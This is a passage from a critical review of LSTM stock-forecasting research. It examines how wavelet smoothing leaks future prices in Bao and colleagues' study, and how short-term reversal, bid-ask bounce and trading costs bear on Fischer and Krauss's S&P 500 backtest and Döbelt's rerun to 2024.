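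The LSTM reads the compressed numbers for the last four days and predicts the next day's close. Bao and colleagues train on two years of data, choose settings on the next three months and test on the three months after that. They repeat this, moving forward a quarter each time, for 24 test quarters from October 2010 to September 2016. They compare the full model with an LSTM with wavelets but no autoencoders, an LSTM with neither, and a plain recurrent network, but not with the persistence forecast.

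The study's trading rule is to buy index futures, contracts whose price follows the index, when the forecast is above the current close, and to sell them short when it is below. Each purchase or sale costs 0.01%. The alternative is to buy and hold the index itself, which costs 0.25% to buy and 0.45% to sell.

### Returns too high for the forecasts

The table gives the full model's price error and the average yearly return of each strategy over the six years.

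| Index | MAPE, full model | Return, full model | Return, wavelets and LSTM | Return, LSTM alone | Return, buy and hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSI 300 | 1.9% | 63.0% | 39.6% | 17.4% | 1.7% |
| Nifty 50 | 1.9% | 45.4% | 23.6% | 15.1% | 3.7% |
| Hang Seng | 1.5% | 64.5% | 36.0% | 25.3% | −1.0% |
| Nikkei 225 | 1.7% | 59.4% | 34.6% | 19.6% | 6.8% |
| S&P 500 | 1.1% | 46.0% | 25.6% | 11.6% | 7.0% |
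| Dow Jones | 1.1% | 64.0% | 38.0% | 18.5% | 5.5% |

The full model made money in all 36 combinations of index and year and beat buy-and-hold in 35. The exception was the S&P 500 in the year to September 2014, when the model earned 9.9% and buy-and-hold earned 13.7%.

The price forecasts are poor. The S&P 500 moved by about 0.7% on an average day in those years, so a persistence forecast, which repeats the last close, would have had a MAPE of about 0.7%, against 1.1% for the full model. The model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual S&P 500 closes, but the persistence forecast would have had a higher correlation.

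The returns are much harder to believe. Bao and colleagues add up the daily profits without reinvesting them, so a trader who predicted the direction of the S&P 500 correctly every day would have earned about 176% a year (252 trading days times an average move of 0.7%). The full model earned 46% after costs of about 5%, so it earned about 51% before costs, or 29% of that maximum. If its correct and incorrect calls fell on days with equally large moves, it got the direction right about 65% of the time. If it did better on days with large moves, as a bell-curve model implies, 59% would have been enough. In that case, the forecasts would still have had a correlation of about 0.29 with the next day's return and explained about 8% of its variance, compared with less than 1% in Fama's early figures for single shares. The Sharpe ratio would have been about 3.

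### How smoothing reveals the next price

In the Haar example, the smoothed price for the first day is 102, the average of that day's close of 100 and the next day's close of 104. Anyone who sees 102 alongside the actual close of 100 can infer that the next close is higher, because the average of two prices exceeds the first only if the second is higher.

A rule with no skill can exploit this leak. Suppose that an index follows a perfect random walk, that a researcher smooths the whole series in blocks of four days, and that the forecast for tomorrow is today's smoothed price. Bao and colleagues' trading rule would then call the direction correctly about 80% of the time on the first two days of each block and 63% of the time on the third. On the fourth day the smoothed price contains no information about the future, so the accuracy is 50%. Overall, the rule would be right about 68% of the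 time and capture half of the movement in the index. On the S&P 500 that would be a return of more than 80% a year after costs, well above what they reported.

Other wavelets have the same flaw. *Tourist arrival forecasting with game-theoretic social influence weighting and deep learning* (2025) includes a proof that the empirical wavelet transform, a related method, gives later observations the same weights as equally distant earlier ones when computing each smoothed value.

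Whether smoothing distorts a test depends on how the researcher applies it.

- **Smoothing only past data.** Each day, the researcher reruns the transform on prices up to that day and feeds the result to the network. An investor could do the same, so nothing leaks.
- **Smoothing the whole series before the split.** The researcher runs the transform once, over training and test periods together, and then cuts the result into windows. Each input can then contain later prices.
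- **Scoring against smoothed prices.** The forecasts may use only past data, but the researcher measures their error against a smoothed version of the actual price, which is easier to predict. This lowers the reported error, as Sitaula and Opitz found in their audit of inflated results, but it produces no trading profit at actual prices.

Bao and colleagues never specify which data the transform covered. Their formulas define the error against the "actual value" and compute profits from the same series, which suggests that they did not score forecasts against smoothed prices. The distinction between the other two possibilities matters most, but the paper doesn't say which applies.

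Splitting the data before smoothing would not have prevented the leak. In the GitHub thread *you are prepocessing test dataset before implementing the model*, programmers rebuilding the model agreed that they could not run the transform over the whole dataset at once, and one of them smoothed each training, validation and test block separately. But a three-month test block has about 63 days, so nearly all of its four-day groups fall entirely within it. The smoothed price on the first day of each group would still depend on the next three days' prices, and the no-skill rule would keep almost all of its 68% accuracy. Instead, the transform has to run again for each forecast, using only data up to that day.

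*WaVeFuse* (2026), which describes a newer model for forecasting share indices, sets its noise thresholds using only the training period. But it still smooths each training period as a whole, so the network learns from inputs that reflect later prices, which are unavailable in real forecasting.

### Attempts to rebuild the model

The most direct evidence comes from an amateur test, HackerNoon's *Can a Wavelet Transform & Stacked Auto-Encoders help*. An LSTM without wavelets predicted the direction of equity indices correctly just over 50% of the time. Accuracy rose to the mid to high 60s when wavelets were applied to the whole series, but fell below 50% when they were applied separately at each time step. The whole-series accuracy is close to the 68% that the no-skill rule achieves on a random walk, and to the 59–65% that Bao and colleagues' S&P 500 returns imply. The number of days tested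 isn't given, so the small differences around 50% mean little, but a jump of 15 points or more from a change in data handling is hard to attribute to chance. Adding the autoencoders slightly lowered the accuracy obtained with leaked information, whereas Bao and colleagues reported much higher returns with them on all six indices.

In 2022 the quantitative analyst Jonathan Kinlay rebuilt part of the model with similar inputs in *Quality Research vs. Poor Research*. Kinlay replaced the LSTM with gradient-boosted trees, which add up the predictions of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of those before it. Kinlay wrote that the trading results on the first test quarter "do not look good"; the post shows them in a chart without figures. Kinlay concluded that future information had probably leaked into the original study, either from applying wavelets to the entire dataset or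 from scaling the data with test-period statistics.

Kinlay's rebuild is weak evidence about the leak. The test covered one quarter and did not include an LSTM. Kinlay posted the code in a forum thread started by Warren Tou, *A DL framework for financial time series using WT SAE and LSTM*. The code appears to cut its training and test periods from a series that had already been smoothed as a whole. If so, the leak was present and the model did badly anyway. In one of the two posted versions, the test inputs also end up on a different scale from the training inputs, which alone could ruin the forecasts. Kinlay also credited the paper with a claim of 90–95% forecast accuracy, which Bao and colleagues never made. The figure seems to come from the full model's price correlations, which average between 0.84 and 0.95 depending on the index. Kinlay's suspicion of the smoothing is reasonable, but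 it rests more on the paper's implausible returns and missing details than on the rebuild. Tou and another programmer whom Kinlay quotes also failed to come close to the published results.

*An Experimental Study Investigating The Effects of Data Pre-processing Methods* (2023) used the same S&P 500 data and smoothed each validation and test day with data up to that day only. The average MAPE was 12.6% for the LSTM alone, 7.9% with wavelets, 3.1% with autoencoders and 3.4% with both. Bao and colleagues reported 1.1% for the same index. The comparison is rough because the error figures come from backtest output and may not measure errors in the price itself. Still, adding wavelets to the autoencoders did not reduce the error, and none of the models was nearly as accurate as the persistence forecast is on the price.

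*Financial Time Series Forecasting using Artificial Neural Networks* (Cardoso, 2020), a master's thesis at ISCTE in Lisbon, left out the wavelets. Cardoso fed 154 variables from 2005 to 2019 through three stacked autoencoders into an LSTM, and scaled each 35-day window by its own range so the scaling used no later data. The models that predicted the S&P 500's price or its percentage change never had a lower average error than the persistence forecast, in tuning or in the final test. Those with the lowest errors had learned to copy the last price. Only the version that predicted the change earned more than buy-and-hold, and it earned only slightly more, before costs.

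In *Recurrent Neural Networks for Financial Time-Series Modelling*, Tsang, Deng and Xie of Swansea University tried to improve Bao and colleagues' model, whose limits they blamed on lost detail, poor starting weights and too little training. They used the same dataset with a different wavelet, new autoencoders and a two-layer LSTM. They reported higher returns than the original in 34 of the 36 index-years, averaging about 149% a year against 57%.

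These returns averaged 124% a year on the S&P 500, roughly three-quarters of what a trader who knew every next move would have earned. The MAPE was 0.4%, a little over half of the index's average daily move, so the forecasts would have had to account for more than half of the variance of the next day's return. Tsang and colleagues scaled each test period with the minimum and maximum of its training period, which rules out a leak through scaling. They do not mention whether the smoothing used later prices. A leak of that kind is by far the most likely explanation for these results, so a second high score from the same type of design does not corroborate the first.

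Based on the rebuilds, smoothing with later prices is the most likely source of most of Bao and colleagues' profits, but this is unproven because no one has rerun the original code.

### The same LSTM with and without the leak

Jiang, Wu and Chen (2024), in *Revisiting the Efficacy of Signal Decomposition in AI-based Time Series Prediction*, measured the effect of the leak in a controlled experiment on six natural series: wave height, wind speed, humidity, solar radiation, air pressure and temperature. An LSTM predicted each observation from the previous 12. In some runs it also received the smooth and detailed parts from a wavelet transform, which Jiang and colleagues computed either once over the whole series or again before each forecast from past data alone. The table gives the MAPE on the last quarter of each series.

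| Series | Persistence | LSTM alone | With wavelets, whole series | With wavelets, past data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave height | 4.18% | 3.78% | 0.90% | 4.23% |
| Wind speed | 30.28% | 30.15% | 6.15% | 30.36% |
| Humidity | 1.94% | 1.90% | 0.17% | 2.40% |
| Solar radiation | 22.79% | 22.92% | 5.49% | 23.33% |
| Air pressure | 0.0106% | 0.0096% | 0.0036% | 0.0105% |
| Temperature | 1.35% | 1.18% | 0.44% | 1.43% |

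With the leak, the wavelets cut the LSTM's error by between 62% and 91%. Without it, they made the forecasts worse on all six series, and worse than persistence on five. Jiang and colleagues found the same pattern with two other decomposition methods, and again when they applied one of those methods to two other kinds of network. Most of the false improvement came from the fastest fluctuations, which carry the most information about the next observation.

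None of the six series is a share price, so the percentages do not carry over to markets, but the direction of the effect should. Weather has real patterns that an LSTM can learn, yet the leak affected the results far more than those patterns did. Daily returns have much weaker patterns, so an LSTM would have even less to learn from them, while a leak would reveal just as much.

### Scaling, shuffling and windows

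Smoothing does not fully explain the 2017 results, because Bao and colleagues' plain LSTM, which had no wavelets, also beat buy-and-hold on all six indices. On the Hang Seng it earned an average of 25.3% a year. With the index's volatility a little under 20%, a six-year average has a standard error of about 8 points, so a rule with no skill would rarely do that well. The paper does not describe how the inputs were scaled. Scaling them with test-period statistics, the other problem Kinlay suspected, could account for a profit of this size.

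*Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* (2025), a study of fault detection in machine bearings, lists scaling with statistics from the entire dataset as a common flaw. For prices, the worst version is to scale each test period by its own mean. A scaled price of −1 at the start of a quarter then means the price is below the quarter's average, so it will probably rise. On a random walk of 63 days, a rule that buys whenever the scaled price is below zero and sells short otherwise gets the direction right about 55% of the time. It captures about 16% of the total movement, which would return over 20% a year after costs on the S&P 500. The plain LSTM earned 11.6% on that index.

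Albelali and Ahmed (2025), in *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting*, tested an LSTM on 1,462 days of mean temperature from 2013 to 2017. With a simple training and test split and 50 passes through the data, its RMSE was 1.63 degrees when they split at random and 1.78 when they split in date order. A random split leaves near-copies of test windows in the training set, which probably accounts for much of the 8% gap, though the two tests also covered different days.

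Albelali and Ahmed's main experiment tested a less obvious error, cutting the series into windows before splitting it. Some windows then cross the boundary, so the same days end up on both sides. They compared this with splitting first and cutting the windows within each part. They tried a split into training and test periods, a split with an additional validation period, and ten-fold cross-validation, in which each tenth of the series serves once as the test set while the model trains on the other nine. The table shows how much lower the RMSE appeared with the leak.

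| Setting | Training and test | Training, validation and test | Ten-fold cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-day window, 1 day ahead | 0.2% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| 7-day window, 1 day ahead | 2.3% | 2.8% | 7.2% |
| 3-day window, 1 day ahead | 0.2% | 4.6% | 4.8% |
| 10-day window, 2 days ahead | −2.5% | 1.6% | 19.3% |
| 10-day window, 3 days ahead | 2.6% | 5.0% | 20.5% |

With the simple splits, leakage changed the results by less than 5%, and in one case the leaky version did slightly worse, which is probably noise. This is consistent with how the splits work. When the data are split in date order, the first test windows begin with a few training days, which a forecaster would already know. Ten-fold cross-validation also trains on data from after the test period, and training windows just after that period can include test days as inputs. The effects were largest for forecasts two or three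 days ahead. The 19.3% figure is uncertain because the clean version's RMSE varied widely between runs, with a mean of 2.09 and a standard deviation of 0.47.

Albelali and Ahmed studied temperature, which follows the seasons and changes slowly, so their percentages are a poor guide to the size of the effect on share prices. But a small leak matters more for shares, where a realistic daily signal lowers the RMSE by only about 0.5%. A leak that lowered it by 2%, which would look minor in the table above, would make a model appear to explain about 4% of the variance, four times as much as that signal. If a pre-trained model's training data covered the test period, it can also bring in a leak that no split of the data will prevent.

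## Ranking large US stocks each day, 1992 to 2015

Fischer and Krauss avoided the errors that inflate many LSTM results. They scaled returns with training-period statistics, tested in date order and did not smooth prices, and they still reported an average profit of 0.46% a day before costs. The study came out as a discussion paper in May 2017 and in a journal in 2018, and EconPapers now lists 361 papers that cite it. The forecasting skill looks real, but it is much less certain that an investor could have collected the profit, because the backtest trades at the same closing prices used to make the forecasts.

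### Index members as they stood at each date

Each of the 23 networks uses the same weights for every share. Its only input for each prediction is that share's last 240 daily returns, without news, trading volume or the company's name. The portfolio buys the ten shares with the highest predicted probability of beating the next day's median return, sells short the ten with the lowest, and replaces them all a day later.

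Using historical membership lists protects the test from survivorship bias, the distortion that comes from trying a rule only on companies that are still in the index. Enron and Lehman Brothers both belonged to the S&P 500 until about the time they went bankrupt, and neither would appear in a sample drawn from the 2015 membership list. The bias is worst for a rule that buys shares after a sharp fall, which is largely what this LSTM does. If two shares fall 20% in a week, and one then gains 5% while the other loses everything, a rule that buys both loses 47.5% on average but appears to earn 5% in a sample of survivors.

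Fischer and Krauss collected the month-end S&P 500 membership lists from December 1989 to September 2015 and downloaded prices for every company that appeared on them. The backtest may still omit a failing company's final losses if its price record stops too early, but the effect is probably small because so few S&P 500 companies fail in any year.

They gave the same task to three models without a memory: a random forest, an ordinary deep network with three hidden layers, and a logistic regression, which is a linear model that outputs a probability. The random forest averages the votes of 1,000 decision trees, each grown on a different random sample of the data. Because these models cannot process a sequence, they received 31 past returns for each share, measured over the last 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 20 days, and over the last 40, 60 and so on up to 240.

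### Results before and after costs

The table covers 5,750 trading days from December 1992 to October 2015, with ten stocks long and ten short. The last column is the trading cost per half-turn, in basis points, at which the average profit would fall to zero.

| Model | Accuracy | Daily return before costs | Daily return after costs | Sharpe ratio before costs | Sharpe ratio after costs | Break-even cost |
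|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 54.3% | 0.46% | 0.26% | 5.8 | 2.3 | 11.5 |
| Random forest | 53.8% | 0.43% | 0.23% | 5.0 | 1.9 | 10.8 |
| Deep network | 53.7% | 0.32% | 0.12% | 2.4 | 0.5 | 8.0 |
| Logistic regression | 52.2% | 0.26% | 0.06% | 1.7 | 0.1 | 6.5 |

Replacing every position every day takes four half-turns, so the break-even cost per half-turn is the daily return before costs divided by four. For the LSTM that is 0.46% / 4, or 11.5 basis points, a little over twice the 5 basis points that Fischer and Krauss assume. They took that figure from a 2010 paper by Marco Avellaneda and Jeong-Hyun Lee on statistical arbitrage, the short-term trading of many shares against one another.

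The deep network is almost as accurate as the random forest but earns a quarter less. Accuracy gives every correct prediction the same weight, whatever the size of the price move, so the deep network presumably did better than the random forest on small moves but worse on large ones.

The LSTM's accuracy is only slightly above the roughly 53% implied by Fama's early figures for single shares, but its profit is large because its picks are volatile. The average position earned 0.23% a day. If correct and incorrect picks landed equally far from the median, that distance was about 2.7%, compared with an average daily move of about 1.7% for shares in the index. At a distance of 2.7%, an accuracy of only 51.9% is enough to cover a charge of 5 basis points.

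The profit also comes from the stocks ranked highest and lowest. Before costs, the LSTM earned 0.25% a day with 50 shares on each side, 0.17% with 100, and 0.10% with 200. A portfolio of 100 a side would have lost money after costs if it had replaced every share every day, but a larger portfolio keeps more of its holdings overnight and so pays less in trading costs.

The LSTM portfolio would have been risky to hold. After costs, its largest peak-to-trough loss was 52%, nearly as much as the US market's 55%. Its worst single-day loss was 22%, against 9% for the market. But Fischer and Krauss report in the journal version that its returns had little exposure to common sources of risk, which an investor who already holds the market would want in an additional investment.

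### Random portfolios and a probability of 10⁻¹⁸⁷

Fischer and Krauss calculated a probability of about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁸⁷ that random guessing would reach the LSTM's accuracy. The portfolio had 20 picks a day for 5,750 days, or 115,000 in all. Guessing would get 57,500 right on average, with a standard deviation of √(115,000 × 0.25), or 170. The LSTM got about 4,900 more right, which is 29 standard deviations above that average.

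This calculation wrongly treats picks made on the same day as independent. If four of the ten shares held long are banks and good news lifts all banks, the network gets four correct calls from one event. Comparing each share with the median removes market-wide movements but not industry-wide ones, and the network often picked disproportionately from one industry. It held an outsized share of technology companies in the late 1990s, financial companies in 2008 and 2009, and oil and gas companies from 2014. Some of this dependence cancels out when the portfolio holds the same industry both long and short.

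The most pessimistic assumption is that all 20 picks on a given day are right or wrong together, which leaves 5,750 independent observations. The standard error of the accuracy is then 0.66 percentage points, so 54.3% is 6.5 standard errors above 50%, which would happen by chance about 1 time in 30 billion. The exponent of 187 therefore means little, but luck is still an implausible explanation for the accuracy. The average return before costs also supports this conclusion, with a t-statistic of 16.9 when each day's portfolio return counts as one observation.

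Fischer and Krauss also simulated 100,000 random traders, each of which bought ten stocks and sold ten short at random on each of the 5,750 days. On average they earned nothing before costs, and the best earned 0.05% a day. This is about what theory predicts. If such a portfolio has a daily standard deviation of 1%, its average return over 5,750 days has a standard error of 0.013%, and the best of 100,000 should be a little over four standard errors above zero.

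The comparison with random traders tests only for luck. It cannot reveal a problem with the prices at which the backtest trades, because the LSTM's picks depend on each share's last trade of the day, which may be slightly too low or too high, and random picks do not.

The evidence that the LSTM beats the random forest is much weaker than the evidence that it beats guessing. A Diebold-Mariano test gave a p-value of 0.0143, just under the threshold of 0.0167 that Fischer and Krauss set for three comparisons, and accounting for dependence between same-day picks could raise it above that threshold. They do not report how much the results vary when the same network starts from different random weights, and that variation can be as large as the gap between two good models. Here the gap was 0.03% a day, so the random forest did nearly as well with 31 summary numbers as the LSTM did with the full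 sequence.

### Three periods

Fischer and Krauss split the record into three periods and report the total profit after costs for each, based on an average of $1 invested each day. The last column of the table is an estimate from those totals. For example, $11 over about 2,020 trading days is 0.54% a day after costs and 0.74% before them. A quarter of the return before costs is about 19 basis points.

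| Period | LSTM | Random forest | Break-even cost per half-turn, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 to 2000 | over $11 | over $8 | about 19 basis points |
| 2001 to 2009 | $4 | $5.60 | about 9 basis points |
| 2010 to October 2015 | about zero | loss of more than $1 | about 5 basis points |

Almost three-quarters of the LSTM's profit came in the first eight years. From 2010 its capital stayed roughly flat after costs.

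Fischer and Krauss suggest that professionals gradually eliminated the profits. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published the LSTM only in 1997, and training one on this much data was impractical until researchers began using graphics processors in the late 2000s. The 1990s returns may therefore reflect a pattern that almost no one could have found at the time. The profits shrank as such methods spread, and Fischer and Krauss write in the abstract of the 2018 version that excess returns "seem to have been arbitraged away" as of 2010.

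The LSTM classified shares more accurately than the random forest in almost every year after 2010, but this advantage no longer earned more than the cost of trading on it. *Deep Learning in Finance* (2017), a press release from the University of Erlangen-Nürnberg, quotes Krauss as saying that early results from networks designed for sequences showed significantly better accuracy, "also in recent years".

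Most of the random forest's 2001–2009 profit came during the financial crisis. Fischer and Krauss suggest this happened because investors in a panic may neglect the relative value of individual shares, and because the resulting mispricing becomes unusually hard to trade on. Fees for borrowing shares rise, regulators may ban short selling, and the gap between buying and selling prices widens. A backtest that charges a constant 5 basis points does not account for these changes.

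The spread of machine learning does not fully explain the decline, because the main pattern the network found had been public since 1990.

### What the network had learned

To see what the LSTM was choosing, Fischer and Krauss averaged the past returns of the shares it picked.

| Average over the 240 days before the trade | Ten shares bought | Ten shares sold short | All shares |
|---|---|---|---|
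| Return on the last day | −1.5% | 1.5% | 0.05% |
| Return over the last 5 days | −4.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |
| Return over the last 20 days | −3.8% | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Return from 240 to 20 days before | 9.1% | 7.8% | 11.7% |
| Standard deviation of daily returns | 3.0% | 3.2% | 2.1% |

Both the shares the network bought and those it sold short were volatile and had lagged the rest of the index over most of the year. The clear difference was in the last few days, as the network bought shares that had just fallen and sold short those that had just risen. This is short-term reversal, which the economists Narasimhan Jegadeesh and Bruce Lehmann each documented in 1990. Fischer and Krauss are impressed that the LSTM found the pattern from daily returns alone, whereas the random forest was given the five-day return as an input. Döbelt later found short-term reversal in an LSTM's signal too.

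They then tested how much of the LSTM's return a simple reversal rule could reproduce. Each day the rule buys the ten shares with the lowest return over the past five days, sells short the ten with the highest, and holds them for one day. It earned 0.23% a day before costs, half as much as the LSTM, and about 0.03% after costs. (The passage introducing the rule gives its return as 0.23 basis points, a misprint for percent.) The rule's break-even cost is under 6 basis points per half-turn.

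A regression of the LSTM's daily returns on those of the rule, run separately for each side of the portfolio, gave

LSTM long return = 0.19% + 0.55 × (rule's long return)

LSTM short return = 0.12% + 0.82 × (rule's short return)

The rule explained 52% of the variance of the LSTM's returns on the long side and 54% on the short side. The regression constants for the two sides add up to 0.31% a day, or 0.11% after costs. Fischer and Krauss attribute this remaining return to more complex patterns in the return sequences.

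The 52% and 54% overstate how closely the network's choices resemble the rule's, because any ten volatile shares rise and fall with the market and the regression does not control for the market's return. The market's daily standard deviation over the period was 1.17%, and the shares that the LSTM bought moved by about 1.2% for each 1% move in the market. Market movements alone would therefore account for nearly 40% of the variance on each side. Average returns are a better guide to the resemblance. In the regression, moving with the rule accounts for 0.15 percentage points of the LSTM's 0.46% average return, or about a third.

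Much of the other two-thirds may also come from reversal, because the rule measures it only crudely. The LSTM was evidently not just picking the shares with the largest losses. Its purchases had fallen by 4% over five days, whereas the ten worst of 500 shares would have fallen by about 11% on average if five-day returns followed a bell curve. More than a third of the 4% fall came on the last day, so the network may give more weight to the most recent return. It could also have learned to recognise shares that tend to rise one day and fall the next. A rule that adds up five days of returns would miss this pattern, which is often caused by the way exchanges record closing prices.

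### Buying at the price that gave the signal

The forecast made on day t uses that day's closing price, and the backtest buys at the same price. A trader could not do exactly this, because an order for the close has to reach the exchange before the closing price exists. Running the network on a price from a few minutes earlier would avoid the problem, probably with little loss of accuracy.

The more serious problem is that a share has two prices at any moment. The bid is the highest price a buyer is offering, and the ask is the lowest price a seller is asking. The difference between them is the spread. An investor who wants to trade at once buys at the ask and sells at the bid. The recorded close is the price of the day's last trade, which may have been at either.

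US share prices moved in steps of an eighth of a dollar until 1997, so the spread was at least 12.5 cents for a share that traded only on those steps. A share worth $40.00 might have a bid of $39.94 and an ask of $40.06. If the day's last trade is at the bid, the close is $39.94. If the next day's last trade is equally likely to be at the bid or the ask, the average close is $40.00. The database then shows an average gain of about 6 cents, or 16 basis points, although the share's value has not changed. An investor who bought at the ask and sold at the bid the next day would have lost the 12.5-cent spread.

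This effect, called bid-ask bounce, looks exactly like short-term reversal, because a share that closes at the bid appears to fall and then recover. If every share that the portfolio bought had closed at the bid, and every share that it sold short had closed at the ask, the backtest would show a profit of 31 basis points a day with no forecasting skill, which is more than the reversal rule's average return. If 70% of the picks had closed on the favourable side and 30% on the other, the false profit would be about 12 basis points a day, or a sixth of the 0.74% a day that the LSTM earned before costs from 1993 to 2000.

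Fischer and Krauss do not discuss trading at the close or test a one-day delay between signal and trade. Either that delay or a test using the midpoint between bid and ask would show how much of the 0.46% came from bid-ask bounce.

The spread also raises the cost of each trade. On the $40 share, an investor who trades at once pays at least half the spread, 16 basis points, on every half-turn. *Another Look at Trading Costs and Short-Term Reversal Profits*, a study of US and European shares from 1990 to 2009, adds a commission of 5 basis points per trade for the 1990s. That commission alone equals Fischer and Krauss's entire charge. With the half-spread, the total is 21 basis points, slightly above the LSTM's estimated break-even cost of 19 for those years, and removing the bounce from the return would lower the break-even cost.

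Many actual trades would have cost less than this calculation assumes. A share priced at $80 has half the percentage cost, and from 1997 prices moved in sixteenths, which halved the minimum spread. In 2001 the exchanges switched to decimal prices, and the smallest step became one cent.

### What large-company trades cost

*Another Look at Trading Costs and Short-Term Reversal Profits* also gives cost estimates that the broker Nomura Securities fitted to actual orders, including commission, the spread and the order's effect on the price. For the 500 largest US companies, the average one-way cost was between 10 and 15 basis points in each year from 1993 to 2000, and about 12.5 over the period. The LSTM's break-even cost was about 19, so on these figures it would still have made money in the 1990s, though less than half of what the backtest shows. From 2001 to 2009 the average cost was about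 10 basis points and the break-even about 9, so it would have made no profit.

These are averages over all 500 companies, but the LSTM's shares were more volatile than average and came slightly more often from the smaller companies in the index. The least-traded tenth cost between 15 and 34 basis points a year to trade from 1993 to 2000. However, the Nomura researchers expected reversal traders to pay somewhat less than their estimates, because these traders buy what others are eager to sell, though the researchers could not quantify the saving.

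The study tested reversal directly. Each day it ranked the 500 largest companies by their return over the past five days, waited one day, then bought the bottom fifth and sold short the top fifth. This earned 71.9 basis points a week before costs but lost 3.0 after Nomura's costs. Waiting a day removes most of the bounce, because a misleading closing price no longer counts as both the signal and the purchase price. Most of the 71.9 basis points must therefore have come from prices that really did reverse.

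The loss came from heavy trading. Each week the strategy bought and sold nearly seven times the capital on one side. A modified version kept each share until it crossed into the other half of the ranking, which cut trading by more than half. This version earned 65.0 basis points a week before costs and 30.5 after costs, and the latter is about 16% a year without compounding. In the decade from 2000, it earned 22.1 basis points a week after costs.

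This is the best evidence for Fischer and Krauss. It shows that short-term reversal among large US companies existed, outlasted the switch to decimal prices, and could cover its trading costs. It also shows that their portfolio was an expensive way to exploit reversal. A share that the LSTM ranked third on Monday and twelfth on Tuesday left the portfolio, although its forecast may have been almost as good as before. The same study cites three less optimistic papers from 1990 to 1995, which found that most of the profits from reversal lay within the gap between bid and ask prices.

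### Reversal as a market maker's pay

Jegadeesh and Titman, in *Short Horizon Reversals and the Bid-Ask Spread*, traced much of the short-term reversal in stock prices to specialists, the dealers the New York Stock Exchange appointed to keep trading orderly. When the public wants to sell more than it wants to buy, a dealer has to buy the surplus, and will do so only at a price low enough that it is likely to rise later.

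Nagel (2011), in *Evaporating Liquidity*, builds this into a model. If x is the amount that the public, on balance, bought from market makers today, the predictable part of tomorrow's price change is

−x / γ

where γ measures how readily market makers take on shares. Heavy public selling makes x negative, so the expected change is a rise. A trader who buys recent losers and sells recent winners is in effect doing the market maker's job, with past returns standing in for the orders that only the market maker sees. The reward shrinks as γ grows, for instance because more firms are competing to do the job.

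The returns of Nagel's reversal strategy, which needed no machine learning, followed nearly the same pattern as those of the LSTM and the random forest. The strategy earned close to 1% a day before costs during the 1998 crisis caused by the collapse of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, and again as technology shares fell in 2000 and 2001. By 2007 it earned less than 0.2% a day, but during the financial crisis it earned more than it had in 1998. Nagel calculated these returns from closing transaction prices, so they include some bid-ask bounce, but the surge of 2007 to 2009 came well after the switch to decimal prices.

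*What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) also attributes the decline to competition. Hedge funds and banks' trading desks began to compete with official market makers, who had always earned their living from the bid-ask spread, and decimal prices narrowed that spread. This explanation fits the record better than the growing use of LSTMs and random forests does, since the simplest version of the trade lost its profits over the same years.

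If the network's profits are payment for acting as a market maker, an investor would have difficulty earning them by following its signals. An investor who buys at the ask and sells at the bid is paying market makers, not being paid as one. To earn the payment, the investor would have to post an offer to buy at the bid and wait for a seller to accept. Sellers are most likely to accept when the price is about to fall further, but a backtest at closing prices assumes that every order is filled.

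Later evidence suggests that little of this reward remains in large companies. In slides from 2024, Dai, Medhat and colleagues describe reversals as fairly weak outside the smallest companies and much weaker since decimal prices arrived. *Short Term Reversals and the Efficiency of Liquidity Provision* tests a slower version of the strategy that ranks shares on the previous month's return. Since 2000, the average return of this version has been statistically indistinguishable from zero for all but the smallest companies.

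Fischer and Krauss acknowledge that a backtest cannot separate true inefficiency from profits that no one could have collected. Their strongest evidence for a real signal comes from 2010 to 2015, when the strategy stopped making money after the costs they assumed. Prices then moved in cents, so with a one-cent spread on a $40 share, bid-ask bounce could add at most 2.5 basis points a day to a long-short portfolio. The LSTM still earned about 20 before costs. An investor who paid 2 basis points per half-turn, the charge Döbelt uses, would have kept about 12. In Döbelt's own test, which runs to 2024, profits never returned to their late-1990s level.

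## The same trading test carried forward to 2024

The results in Fischer and Krauss end in October 2015, after almost six years in which the LSTM's returns only about covered its trading costs. That weak period might have been temporary, or the pattern might have disappeared permanently. Döbelt reran the test on S&P 500 members from January 1995 to December 2024, with the first trades in 1998. The network still picked shares better than chance. But over the 27 years it earned only a fifth as much per day before costs as the 2017 version, and its Sharpe ratio after costs was below that of the US market.

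### The new design

The daily task, historical membership lists and portfolio of ten long and ten short positions are the same as before, but most of the network is different.

Each network's input is 60 past daily returns instead of 240, which covers only about three months and captures almost nothing of momentum. Each network trades for one calendar year, so a reader can trace a good or bad year to a single set of weights, which Döbelt has published.

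The main version stacks three layers of 25 cells where Fischer and Krauss used one. The first two layers each pass their output for all 60 days to the next layer, and the forecast uses only the third layer's output on the last day. This gives the network about 13,000 weights instead of 2,752. A larger network memorises noise more easily, so Döbelt added several safeguards, including weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. Both studies use dropout, which switches off a random selection of inputs and cells during training so that the network cannot depend on any one of them.

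The 2017 network gives a utility and a chip maker the same forecast if their recent returns are the same. Döbelt's sector version addresses this limitation by assigning each of 11 sectors a pair of numbers, called an embedding, which training adjusts like any other weights. The pair joins the 25 outputs of the last layer just before the forecast, so every share in a sector gets the same push towards class 1 or class 0, whatever its own returns have been. This adds only 26 weights to the network.

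Another version takes five macroeconomic and financial series as inputs alongside the returns: oil returns, gold futures, the VIX index of expected volatility, the ten-year Treasury yield, and the gap between that yield and the three-month rate. These values are the same for all 500 shares on any given day, so the network cannot rank shares from them alone. They can only change how it responds to a share's returns, for instance by giving a recent fall more weight when volatility is high. They also make it easier for the network to memorise the training data, because three years of training contain only about 750 different days. Without dropout on the inputs, this version overfitted severely.

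Döbelt replaced the negative oil price of 20 April 2020 with 14.14, interpolated from the neighbouring days. This is a look-ahead leak because it put the next day's price into the input, but one day's oil price can hardly have affected the results.

### Does the longer window leak?

Döbelt also chose the shorter window to avoid overlap between training and trading data, which he treats as a leak. By Döbelt's count, Fischer and Krauss kept the final 150 training days for validation, so the window for the first forecast included 90 returns already used to fit the network's weights.

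A leak inflates test results only if the training data contain information about the outcomes being tested. This happens when the targets span several days. If a network learns to predict 20-day returns, the outcomes of its last training examples reach 20 days into the test period, so the researcher has to drop those examples. Here every target covers one day, and the last is known before trading begins, so the 90 old returns are harmless.

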